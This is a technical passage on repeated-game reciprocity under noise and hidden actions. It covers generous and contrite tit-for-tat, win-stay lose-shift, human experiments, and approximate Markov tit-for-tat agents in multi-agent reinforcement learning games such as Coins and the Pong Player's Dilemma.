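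## Mistaken moves and how reciprocal strategies recover

Most of the calculations so far assume that players make the moves they intend. In practice, a message can get lost or a worker can fall ill, and the partner sees only a failure to cooperate. Noise of 1% was enough to keep tit-for-tat from winning when Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament. Let ε be the chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move.

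### One accident between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated for nine rounds. In round 10, Ann defects by accident.

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | D (accident) | C | D | C |
| Bob | C | C | D | C | D |

In round 11, Bob copies Ann's defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They then take turns exploiting each other, and only another accident can end the pattern. If the player who is about to retaliate cooperates instead, both return to cooperating. If the player who is about to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until another accident restarts the alternation.

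In the long run, all four outcomes are equally common, however small ε is. Ann's move in round 10 copies Bob's in round 9, which copies Ann's in round 8, and so on back to the start. The whole game therefore consists of two separate chains of moves, and each round contains one move from each chain. Let pₙ be the probability that a chain's move in round n is cooperation. The next move matches it unless an accident happens, so

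pₙ₊₁ = (1 − ε)pₙ + ε(1 − pₙ), which gives pₙ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(pₙ − ½).

The distance between each player's probability of cooperating and ½ is multiplied by 1 − 2ε every round, so each player ends up cooperating half the time. Accidents in one chain don't affect the other, so each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Murase and Baek (2020) point out in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* that two players who choose at random do just as well.

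A smaller error rate only delays the decline. At ε = 1%, each player cooperates with probability 91% in round 10 and 57% in round 100. In a match with δ = 0.9, the discounted average payoff is 2.90 a round, so errors seriously reduce payoffs only when a match is long enough to contain several of them.

In a long match with 1% noise, a player who always cooperates earns about 2.96 a round against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat earns 2.25 against itself. An earlier section showed that a patient victim does better to ignore a defection than to retaliate. Without noise, two tit-for-tat players never face that choice. Noise eventually leads them into every possible situation, including this one, so retaliating lowers their actual payoffs and the pair is no longer in Nash equilibrium.

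Grim trigger fares worse because one accident by either player leads to permanent defection, in which each player earns about 1 point a round. At ε = 1%, the first accident comes in round 50 on average.

### Generous tit-for-tat

The simplest repair is to let some defections pass. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise and that some unconditional generosity can remedy this. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and after a defection it cooperates with probability g. The software library EGTtools sets

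g = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)).

Each term is the most generosity a player can show before one way of cheating becomes profitable. A very patient partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages (5 + 3g)/2, which exceeds 3 if g is above 1/3. A partner who always defects averages 1 + 4g, which exceeds 3 if g is above 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so g = 1/3.

Suppose Ann and Bob both play a strategy that forgives a defection with probability 1/3, and Ann defects by accident. If Bob retaliates, Ann has the same chance of forgiving him, and so on. The retaliation lasts two more rounds on average.

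The table compares levels of generosity in a very long game. The pair's average assumes 1% noise, and the cheaters' averages ignore noise.

| Chance of forgiving (g) | Each player's average in a pair | Partner who alternates | Partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.4 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3 |

Forgiving defections more often shortens feuds but increases the payoff from cheating. Forgiving one defection in ten already recovers most of the payoff that tit-for-tat loses to mistakes. Raising g, the probability of forgiving a defection, above 1/3 adds almost nothing and makes cheating profitable.

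The strategy must forgive less often when partners are less patient. A partner that defects once gains 2 points now and loses 3(1 − g) points on average in the next round, so g can be at most 1 − 2/(3δ). This limit is 26% at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3.

Molander's claim that a player can be generous without risking exploitation is right in the sense that, at the correct level of generosity, a selfish partner gains nothing by cheating. But a partner who defects anyway still limits the generous player to 0.67 points a round, where tit-for-tat would get 1.

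### Contrite tit-for-tat

Generosity requires Bob to forgive a defection without knowing whether it was an accident. Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, relies instead on Ann, who knows when she has made a mistake and accepts Bob's punishment without retaliating.

Contrite tit-for-tat gives each player a good or bad standing. A player in good standing who defects keeps that standing if the partner is in bad standing and loses it otherwise. A player in bad standing regains good standing by cooperating. A player following the strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

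Ann's accidental defection puts her in bad standing. In the next round, she cooperates while Bob defects, which makes up for her defection. Both are then in good standing and return to cooperating.

This also removes the weakness in tit-for-tat's threat. Bob gets 5 for punishing Ann and 3 for letting her off, and cooperation resumes in the following round either way, so punishing is in his interest. Contrite tit-for-tat needs the same patience (δ ≥ 2/3) as tit-for-tat to deter cheating, and a constant defector gains no more from it than from tit-for-tat.

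Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, simulated populations that began with constant defection and had an error rate of 0.1%. Contrite tit-for-tat or a close relative took over in 79 of 100 runs when T was 5.5, and in 71 when T was 3.5.

The repair depends on the players agreeing about what happened. If Bob mistakes Ann's cooperation for a defection, he defects and believes he is justified. Ann sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it, and Bob sees her punishment as a second offence. They end up taking turns exploiting each other, as two tit-for-tat players would. The simulations included only mistaken moves, not misread ones, which gives contrition an advantage.

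The rule also needs more than a record of recent moves. In a long run of alternating defections, only the player who started it is in bad standing, and the last few rounds don't show who that was. Murase and Baek show that four internal states are enough to track both players' standing.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. If Ann defects by accident, she earns 5 and defects again, while Bob earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. WSLS corrects a misread move in much the same way.

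WSLS also guards against the gradual spread of unconditional cooperators. Tit-for-tat and its generous version treat unconditional cooperators as well as they treat their own kind, so unconditional cooperators can become more common and make the population an easy target for defectors. A WSLS player who defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 and keeps defecting.

However, WSLS punishes a cheat with only one round of mutual defection. This makes cheating unprofitable only if δ > (T − R)/(R − P). Since δ is less than 1, 2R must exceed T + P. With the usual payoffs, both sides equal 6, so WSLS cannot sustain cooperation between selfish players, as an earlier section showed. If T were 4, it could do so whenever δ is above 1/2.

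Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant, Prudent Pavlov, that solves this by returning to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. Cheating then brings no net gain if δ is above 0.618, as with the two-round punishments described earlier. The variant also recovers from misread moves.

### What the repairs cost

A strategy can lose points by recovering slowly from accidents or by letting a defector exploit it. The table shows how far one accident lowers the players' joint payoff below the usual 6 points a round when both use the same strategy. The last column gives long-run averages without noise.

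| Strategy | Joint loss from one accident | Average against a constant defector (own, defector's) |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 a round until the next accident | 1, 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1, then 4 a round for good | 1, 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 3 on average | 0.67, 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1, 1 |
| WSLS | 5 | 0.5, 3 |
| Prudent Pavlov | 9 | 0.67, 2.33 |
| TFT-ATFT | 6 | 1, 1 |

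Contrite tit-for-tat does well at both recovering from mistakes and resisting exploitation. A player who defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation and keeps cooperating, so the victim doesn't need to forgive deliberate defections.

TFT-ATFT, which Murase and Baek analyse, achieves something similar by remembering the last two rounds. It normally plays tit-for-tat, but after its own mistake it temporarily does the opposite of what tit-for-tat would do. No partner can outscore it in the long run. After defecting by mistake, Ann defects again while Bob retaliates, then cooperates while he defects once more, and both cooperate from the fourth round on.

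### Taking turns to move

In many exchanges, such as doing favours, people act one after the other. Researchers usually model these with a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger benefit b.

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) doesn't restore cooperation after a mistake when players take turns. A WSLS player cooperates if the last two moves match and defects if they differ. Suppose Ann defects by accident after Bob cooperates. The moves differ, so Bob defects. Ann sees two defections and cooperates. Her move differs from Bob's, so he defects again, and then she defects for the same reason. Bob now sees two defections and cooperates, and Ann defects. The sequence defect, defect, cooperate repeats until another accident. When players move simultaneously, both react to the same round, so they can return to cooperation together. Here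 they can't, because each reacts to a different pair of moves.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared 26 simple strategies in this game. The most successful, Forgiver, answers a defection by defecting once and then cooperates whatever the partner has done. With b = 3, c = 1, 5% noise and 100 rounds, two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each out of a possible 200. Two WSLS players earned 106.5 each, two tit-for-tat players 104.5 and two grim players 28.1. But Forgiver lost 36.1 points against a constant defector, which earned 148.4.

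Zagorsky and colleagues then let the more successful strategies spread, starting from random mixtures. In 77% of cases, the population settled on a cooperative mixture that was 83% Forgiver. In the rest, grim trigger or constant defection won. With b = 2, a mixture led by Forgiver emerged in only 33% of cases. Forgiver needs other strategies to support it partly because it isn't a best response to itself, as always cooperating earned more against it (177.2).

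Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, worked out which strategies can sustain full cooperation (apart from accidents) as a Nash equilibrium when the game never ends. They considered strategies that depend only on each player's latest move. Such strategies exist only if

ε < ½(1 − c/b).

Against a partner playing generous tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates gives up c and raises the chance that the partner cooperates next by (1 − 2ε)(1 − g), where ε is the error rate and g is the probability that the partner forgives a defection. Errors reduce this effect because they make the partner's response depend less on the player's choice. The partner's cooperation is worth b, so cooperating is worthwhile only if (1 − 2ε)(1 − g)b ≥ c. If errors are too common, this condition fails even when the partner never forgives (g = 0). The limit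 on ε is then 1/3 when b is three times c, and 1/6 when b is one and a half times c.

Even when noise is below the limit, a strategy must always cooperate after its partner has cooperated, even if it defected itself. After both have defected, it must cooperate with one exact probability, which is about 65% when b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 2%. Generous tit-for-tat forgives every defection with that probability. At the other extreme, Stochastic Firm-but-Fair cooperates with that probability after mutual defection but never forgives a partner who has just exploited it.

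All these equilibrium strategies involve chance, so they exclude deterministic rules such as Forgiver. None is evolutionarily stable, because unconditional cooperators or tit-for-tat players can spread by drift and make the population easier to invade. In simulations with 2% noise, populations cooperated less when players took turns than when they moved simultaneously, but there was hardly any difference without noise.

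### How people handle noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which deliberate noise sometimes changed their moves. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. The chance of another round was 7/8, so matches lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8 units, depending on the treatment.

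The table covers the treatments in which cooperating gave 8 units. It uses each session's last four matches, when people had some experience. The strategy shares are statistical estimates.

| Error rate | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
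| Share playing tit-for-tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Share playing strategies that ignore a first defection | 40% | 82% | 63% |
| Share always defecting | 7% | 5% | 23% |

Noise made people more patient, and many explained that they had assumed a first defection was an accident. With an error rate of 1/16, the most common strategies were tit-for-three-tats (42%), which defects only after three defections in a row, and tit-for-two-tats (24%). The researchers found no sign that anyone used WSLS, although it was an equilibrium strategy at an error rate of 1/8 with these payoffs.

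Patience was also profitable when cooperation was valuable enough. With a benefit of 8 units and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 units a match against the estimated mix of players, compared with 25.4 for WSLS and 21.0 for constant defection. With a benefit of 3 units, mutual defection was the only equilibrium, constant defection earned the most, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. They cooperated in 49% of rounds with a benefit of 4 units, 61% with 5 and 59% with 8. Risk dominance, which predicts cooperation fairly well without noise, would have placed the main increase between 4 and 5 units, but it came between 3 and 4, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium.

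Fudenberg and colleagues doubt that kindness explains the leniency, because people who gave more money away in a separate task were not consistently more lenient or forgiving. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one replication attempt, which found a significant effect in the same direction as the original. Strict reciprocity may make people less cooperative when there is noise. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played tit-for-tat, and argue for generosity.

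A player can exploit tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round, which never triggers its punishment. With the usual payoffs and no noise, the exploiter averages 4 points a round and its partner 1.5, so two tit-for-two-tats players are not in equilibrium. Almost nobody in the experiment tried this. With the 8-unit benefit, even the best exploitative strategy that the researchers tested would have earned only 0.2% more than tit-for-two-tats.

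Noise can even make a lenient threat effective. One strategy cooperates until there have been defections in two consecutive rounds and then defects forever. A partner can safely defect in the first round if there is no noise, but noise makes this risky because an accidental defection in the next round would trigger permanent defection. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, with the 8-unit benefit, this strategy is an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3% and 28%, but not when there are no errors.

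## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat: reciprocity in games played over many steps

The strategies described so far depend on each move counting as either cooperation or defection, but moves in a sequential social dilemma have no such labels. A player in Coins who steps left may be heading for its own coin, heading for its partner's, or getting out of the way. Copying that step would achieve nothing, so tit-for-tat needs other ways to judge what a partner has done and to respond.

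The agent may also have only one game, so it can punish only later in that game, whereas Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm punishes in the next repetition. Lerer and Peysakhovich called their solution approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). It is approximate because it uses neural networks and simulations to estimate quantities that the theory treats as known.

An amTFT agent switches between two learned behaviours, neither of which needs memory. Reciprocity does need memory, though *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper relating game theory to reinforcement learning, points out that one bit is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat. An amTFT agent keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by cheating and a count of the punishment steps that remain.

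### Learning to cooperate and to defect

Lerer and Peysakhovich get both behaviours from self-play, in which agents train by playing each other. In one training run, each agent's reward is the sum of both players' rewards, and the agents learn a cooperative policy. In the other, each agent receives only its own reward, and they learn a defecting policy. Selfish self-play tends to end in defection, as a later section discusses, but here the defecting policy is useful as the punishment.

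Besides Coins, they used the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. Each score lowers the pair's total by 1, so the pair does best if nobody scores. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, describe training 18 pairs of agents to maximize their own points and 18 pairs to maximize the sum of both players' points. The selfish agents tried hard to win every point. The agents trained on the sum learned to hit the ball gently straight to each other.

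### Measuring what the partner gained

During a game, the agent watches its partner's actions and compares them with what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. If they differ, it estimates how much the partner gained. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the partner can expect if it takes action a in state s while the agent cooperates, and both follow the cooperative policies from the next step on. If the cooperative policy would have chosen action c, the partner's debit for that step is

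d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c).

Because both terms assume cooperation afterwards, the debit measures only the gain from this one departure. In Coins, for example, taking the other player's coin produces a debit of roughly 1. A clumsy move that gains nothing produces a debit of zero or less, even though the agent did not expect it.

The agent can train a neural network to estimate Q or use rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. For rollouts, the agent makes many copies of the current state. The partner takes its actual action in half of the copies and the cooperative action in the other half. Both players then cooperate in all the copies, and the estimated debit is the difference between the partner's average rewards in the two halves.

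This can take a lot of simulation. Suppose the partner's reward varies between continuations with a standard deviation of 5 points, because coins appear in random places. With 100 simulations of each kind, the estimated debit has a standard error of 0.7, which is almost as large as the gain from stealing a coin. With 1,000 of each, it is 0.22. The errors also accumulate, so after 100 estimates with 1,000 simulations of each kind, the running account would typically be wrong by about 2 points, as if the partner had stolen two coins or given two back.

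The agent therefore adds up the debits and does not retaliate until the total passes a threshold. A high threshold prevents false alarms, but it also lets a partner cheat a little without being punished.

### Choosing the length of the punishment

Once the account passes the threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps, then clears the account and returns to cooperating. It chooses k by simulation too, comparing what the partner would earn if both players cooperated throughout with what the partner would earn if both defected for k steps and then cooperated. The punishment is long enough when the partner's loss exceeds its accumulated debit.

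In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator produces a debit of 2, and each round of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 2. One round therefore only cancels the gain, while two rounds leave the defector 2 points worse off. When future payoffs are discounted, two rounds deter defection if δ is above 0.618, as with the two-round punishments described earlier.

The table shows the long-run averages against a partner who always defects, with a threshold low enough for a single defection to trigger punishment.

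| Rounds of punishment (k) | Agent's average | Constant defector's average | Defector's average if it cooperated instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 3 |

With a threshold of 3, the agent would not punish the first defection. The second defection would raise the account to 4, and the agent would then need to punish for three rounds instead of two.

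Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, use a similar calculation for games that restart after each repetition. They divide the gain from defecting by the loss from one punished repetition and round up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives 2/2 = 1, the break-even case. That is enough for their purpose, because an equilibrium requires only that cheating bring no gain, but an indifferent learner has no reason to stop cheating. To punish a cheater, the other players try to minimize its payoff, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT agent just plays selfishly.

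When two agents both use punishments of fixed length, one accidental defection can set off repeated retaliation. Suppose Ann and Bob both use k = 2 with a low threshold, and each ignores the other's moves while punishing. If Ann defects by accident in round 10, Bob defects in rounds 11 and 12. Ann cooperates in round 11, sees Bob defect, and defects in rounds 12 and 13. Bob returns to cooperating in round 13, sees Ann defect, and defects again in rounds 14 and 15.

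| Round | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | D (accident) | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Bob | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |

From round 11 on, each player averages (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2 points per round, less than the 2.5 that two tit-for-tat players average when they take turns defecting. With a higher threshold, one accident wouldn't trigger punishment, but the account doesn't decay, so accidents add up in a long game.

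### The theorem and its assumptions

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a selfish partner's best response to an idealized version of the strategy is to cooperate while the agent is cooperating and to defect while the agent is punishing. In this version the agent knows the exact policies and values, so it needs no threshold to allow for errors. Since the agent starts by cooperating, a partner that plays its best response cooperates throughout and is never punished.

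The proof uses the fact that, with discounting, a player who cannot improve a plan by changing a single action cannot improve it at all. It is therefore enough to check single deviations in the two phases.

- During punishment, nothing the partner does can shorten the punishment, and by assumption defecting is the best reply to a defector, so the partner defects.
- During cooperation, a departure gains the partner at most its debit d. The agent then defects for long enough to cost the partner more than d, so the departure doesn't pay.

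The argument assumes, among other things, that cooperative policies are interchangeable, so that any player's cooperative policy works equally well with any other's. If two drivers have learned to keep to different sides of the road, each is following a cooperative policy, but neither benefits, and one may treat the other's driving as defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich do not address this coordination problem.

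Another is that mutual defection is an equilibrium even when the players know it will last only k steps. This holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best move in every round. In a game with a board, the partner might do better to spend the last steps of a punishment getting into position for the cooperation that follows. The partner would then lose less than the agent calculated, and k might be too short.

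Mutual defection must also be bad enough for the partner, and the partner patient enough, that some value of k outweighs the gain from defecting. No value of k is enough if the game is about to end, or if the partner earns no more from cooperation than from mutual defection. The second case can arise when the largest joint reward requires one player to do unrewarded work.

The theorem covers only the partner's incentives. It doesn't show that the neural networks will learn policies with these properties, so experiments are needed to test whether they do.

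### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich score a strategy on three measures. SelfMatch is its average payoff against itself. Safety is its payoff against a defector minus a defector's payoff against another defector, so a strategy that cannot be exploited scores 0. IncentC is a partner's payoff from cooperating with the strategy minus its payoff from defecting against it, so a positive value means the partner does better by cooperating.

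The Coins values for the two fixed policies in the table follow from the average scores in the first section, and the Pong values come from Peysakhovich and Lerer.

| Game | Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Coins | Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Coins | amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Pong | Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
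| Pong | Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

In both games, amTFT is the only one of the three strategies that makes cooperation the better choice for its partner. In Coins, two amTFT agents earn 93% of what two unconditional cooperators earn. Against a defector, an amTFT agent scores 16 points less than it would under mutual defection, while an unconditional cooperator scores 58 points less. Part of the amTFT agent's loss comes from its design, because it starts by cooperating and returns to cooperation after each punishment.

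The incentive is much weaker in Pong. A player who defects gains 12.3 points against an unconditional cooperator but loses 2.6 against amTFT. Two amTFT agents playing each other also lose 1.6 points each, while two unconditional cooperators lose none. False alarms would explain the amTFT agents' losses, since a ball that goes slightly astray can look like an attempt to score, but the averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

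Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a grim trigger version, which behaved like a pure defector. Errors in the policies and estimates affect it the same way accidental moves do, because one false alarm ends cooperation.

The captions of the two results tables in their appendix appear to be swapped, because the table captioned as Pong shows large positive payoffs for both players, while rewards in Pong always add up to zero or less. Some of the appendix's Pong figures also disagree with those in the main text. These discrepancies don't change the ranking of the strategies, but they make the exact size of the Pong results less certain.

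### Teaching a selfish learner

The incentive only matters if the partner responds to it. To test whether a partner would, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed an amTFT agent's rules and trained a selfish learner against it. The learner came to cooperate.

A partner with a fixed policy would not have had this effect. In Coins, a selfish learner gains 41 points by grabbing every coin when its partner always cooperates and 58 when its partner defects, but loses 33 when its partner plays amTFT. A learner that improves its own score by trial and error can discover this loss without understanding amTFT's rule.

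Unlike a stranger in a single game, though, the learner had many games in which to find this out. A partner with a fixed habit of defecting will keep defecting, and the agent can only limit its losses. So the teaching result supports using amTFT with partners who learn or who know the agent's rule, but it provides little evidence about a single game with a partner who does neither.

Morri and colleagues use a simpler rule for switching to punishment, and their agent also taught a selfish learner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent adds up how much less value its partner's actions bring it than a cooperative partner's would, and it starts punishing when the total passes a threshold. The total cannot fall below zero, so good behaviour can make up for earlier shortfalls but not later ones. The agent does not need to know the partner's rewards, and it can learn its cooperative and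 punishing policies while playing. But the length of the punishment is fixed in advance, so it may not outweigh what the partner gained.

The method worked in small games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, pairs of selfish PPO learners earned a joint reward of 4, while a PPO learner paired with an agent using the method reached the maximum of 8. The method was also tested in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Selfish pairs earned 14 in total out of a possible 20. A PPO learner earned 19.3 together with an agent that had learned its policies beforehand, and 16.8 with one still learning them, though the last result is uncertain because the spread between runs was 2.9.

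Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, the river-cleaning game. The switching agent tried to use its beam, which knocks the other player out for five rounds, 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 for agents in self-play. Its partner cleaned somewhat more, but the pair earned 16 on average, compared with the 18 reported earlier for an agent that never punished. The spreads overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, it makes sense that punishing a partner this way would lower earnings, since the agent needs the work its partner would otherwise be doing.

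*Towards cooperation in learning games* applies the same idea to the learning process. Its learning tit-for-tat agents follow an agreed schedule for improving joint welfare and punish a partner whose learning appears to depart from it. They infer departures from the partner's behaviour because they cannot fully observe its policy.

### In what sense the agent is self-interested

An amTFT agent does not maximize its own payoff at every step. It learned to cooperate by training to maximize the sum of both players' rewards, and its switching rule does not maximize any payoff. If it discovered during a game that its partner never punished defection, it would keep cooperating, while a self-interested agent would start to exploit the partner.

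An owner who cares only about its own score can have reason to deploy an amTFT agent. Suppose the owner has to choose between amTFT and a constant defector for a game of Coins. If the partner always defects, amTFT scores 16 points less than defecting would. If the partner also uses amTFT, amTFT scores about 33 points more than defecting would, assuming that it does about as well against itself as an unconditional cooperator does against it. The owner should then choose amTFT if more than about a third of possible partners also use it. In Pong, where the loss is 5.2 points and the gain is 2.6, the share has to be about two thirds.

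The case for amTFT is stronger when partners adapt to the agent. An adaptable partner cooperates with amTFT and defects against a defector, so an owner who chooses amTFT over a defector gets about 63 instead of 2 in Coins, and −1.6 instead of −5.9 in Pong. If all the other partners always defect, amTFT is still the better choice as long as about a fifth of partners are adaptable in Coins, or a little over half in Pong.

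These calculations leave out other agents that the owner could deploy. A selfish owner need not define cooperation by the sum of the rewards. It could train an agent to pursue an outcome that gives the owner more, and to punish any partner that tries to get an equal share. As with the extortion strategies discussed earlier, the partner would still gain by complying as long as it got more than it would from mutual defection.

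### What the agent has to know

The debit depends on the partner's rewards, so the agent must know them during both training and play. In Coins, the rules specify these rewards. Agents negotiating for two companies would know much less about each other's interests, and each company would have a reason to misreport its own.

The agent must also see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe amTFT as complex or even impossible to use when players cannot observe everything, and they propose judging a partner by outcomes instead, which the next section explains. Even with full information, amTFT needs either a well-trained estimate of Q or a simulator accurate enough for rollouts.

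In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) also object that reciprocity should match a range of behaviour, not just choose between pure cooperation and pure defection, which may not be well defined. They trained "imitator" agents that receive an extra reward for treating their partner as well as the partner treats them. One version measured good treatment in Coins by counting recent thefts. In another, a neural network learned to estimate how each action affects the other player's later rewards.

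A selfish learner paired with an imitator took fewer of its partner's coins, and the pair earned more than two selfish learners. But neither version came close to amTFT's nearly perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues give no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They suggest that an agent can reciprocate more precisely by learning purely cooperative and purely defecting behaviour in advance and simulating the results, where this is possible. The two methods suit different situations, and the objection matters most in games where nobody can say in advance what full cooperation would look like.

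### Settling what counts as a fair split

Players in different positions may disagree about whether to maximize the sum of their rewards. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players get a reward only if they choose the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The first has the larger total (5 against 4), but the second is better for the player who gets less (2 against 1). If the players insist on different principles, both get nothing.

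They built a general version of amTFT that can learn its cooperative policy from any measure of joint welfare, not only the sum. Agents trained separately cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. In games like the one above, the agents did slightly worse even when they used the same measure, and much worse when one maximized the sum and the other also valued equality.

An amTFT agent handles such disagreements badly in two ways. In the simple matching game, it doesn't react at all, because a partner who chooses the other option gains nothing from the mismatch, so there is no debit to punish. In an unequal version of Coins, it reacts too strongly. The total reward in that game is highest if both players always collect a shared coin together, although one gains more from it. A partner trained to value equality sometimes also takes coins of its own to make up the difference. The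 agent counts this as cheating and punishes it, so the pair loses the benefit of cooperation even though neither was trying to exploit the other.

To fix this, Stastny and colleagues give the agent a set of acceptable principles. If the partner's behaviour fits a different principle from the one the agent is using, the agent picks again from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Cooperation improved considerably when at least one of the two agents was flexible in this way, and in the matching game it failed only if the two sets had no principle in common. But an agent that accepts either the larger total or the more equal split ends up with whichever one its partner insists on, so a selfish owner has reason to train an agent that accepts only the principle that favours the owner.

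## Hidden actions and consequentialist conditional cooperation

A player using tit-for-tat or amTFT needs to see what its partner did, but often a player sees only a result that depends partly on chance. A firm whose sales fall may not know whether a rival has secretly cut its price or customers are buying less overall. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring. It differs from the noise discussed earlier, where a move sometimes went wrong but both players saw the actual move.

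### When both players see the same unreliable signal

Suppose Ann and Bob play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.9 and never see each other's moves. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are now averages, so neither player can work out the other's move from their own payoff. After each round they both see a signal that is either good or bad, and it is bad 10% of the time even if both cooperate. They cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever.

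Let V be the total value of this arrangement to Ann. She gets 3 now. In the next round, cooperation continues with probability 0.9, and otherwise permanent defection begins, which is worth 10:

V = 3 + 0.9(0.9V + 0.1 × 10).

This gives V = 20.5, or about 2.05 a round instead of 3. If Ann cheats, she gains 2 points but raises the chance of a bad signal from 10% to q. A bad signal lowers her expected future payoff by 0.9 × (20.5 − 10) = 9.5 points, so cheating doesn't benefit her if 9.5(q − 0.1) ≥ 2, or q is at least 31%. With these payoffs, the general condition is that q is at least twice the false-alarm rate plus (1 − δ)/δ, so cheating must at least double the chance of a bad signal, however patient the players are.

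Neither player cheats in this equilibrium, so every punishment falls on an honest partner, and both players know it. They still have to punish after bad signals, because otherwise cheating would have no downside.

A shorter punishment wastes less. Suppose both players defect for a fixed number of rounds after a bad signal, ignore signals during that time, and then cooperate again.

| Rounds of punishment | Average payoff per round | Lowest q that deters cheating |
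|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 | 78% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 47% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 37% |
| Forever | 2.05 | 31% |

If cheating raises the chance of a bad signal to 50%, five rounds of punishment are enough, and each player averages 2.46.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) applies this idea to cartels. The firms see the market price but not one another's output, and demand varies unpredictably. They restrict output as long as the price stays above a threshold. A lower price sets off a price war, in which they compete normally for several periods before restricting output again. In this model, price wars keep the cartel together, though an outsider might mistake one for the cartel's collapse.

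More patience would not bring Ann and Bob much closer to 3 points a round. If q is 50%, a player must lose at least 5 points after a bad signal to deter cheating, because cheating gains 2 points and makes a bad signal 40 percentage points more likely. Honest players see a bad signal in one round out of ten, so they lose at least 0.5 points a round on average. If both players lose the same amount after a bad signal, neither can average more than 2.5 points a round at any value of δ.

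The signal doesn't indicate who cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves that sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible, individually rational payoffs if the signals are informative enough. It mainly requires that, for some patterns of play, no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another. Ann and Bob's signal doesn't meet this condition, because cheating by either player makes a bad signal more likely.

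If Ann's cheating left different traces from Bob's, Ann and Bob could punish only the likely culprit. The suspect might have to cooperate for a round while the other defects, which lowers their joint payoff from 6 to 5, compared with 2 for a round of mutual defection. Most of what the suspect loses goes to the other player, so false alarms waste much less than they do under mutual defection.

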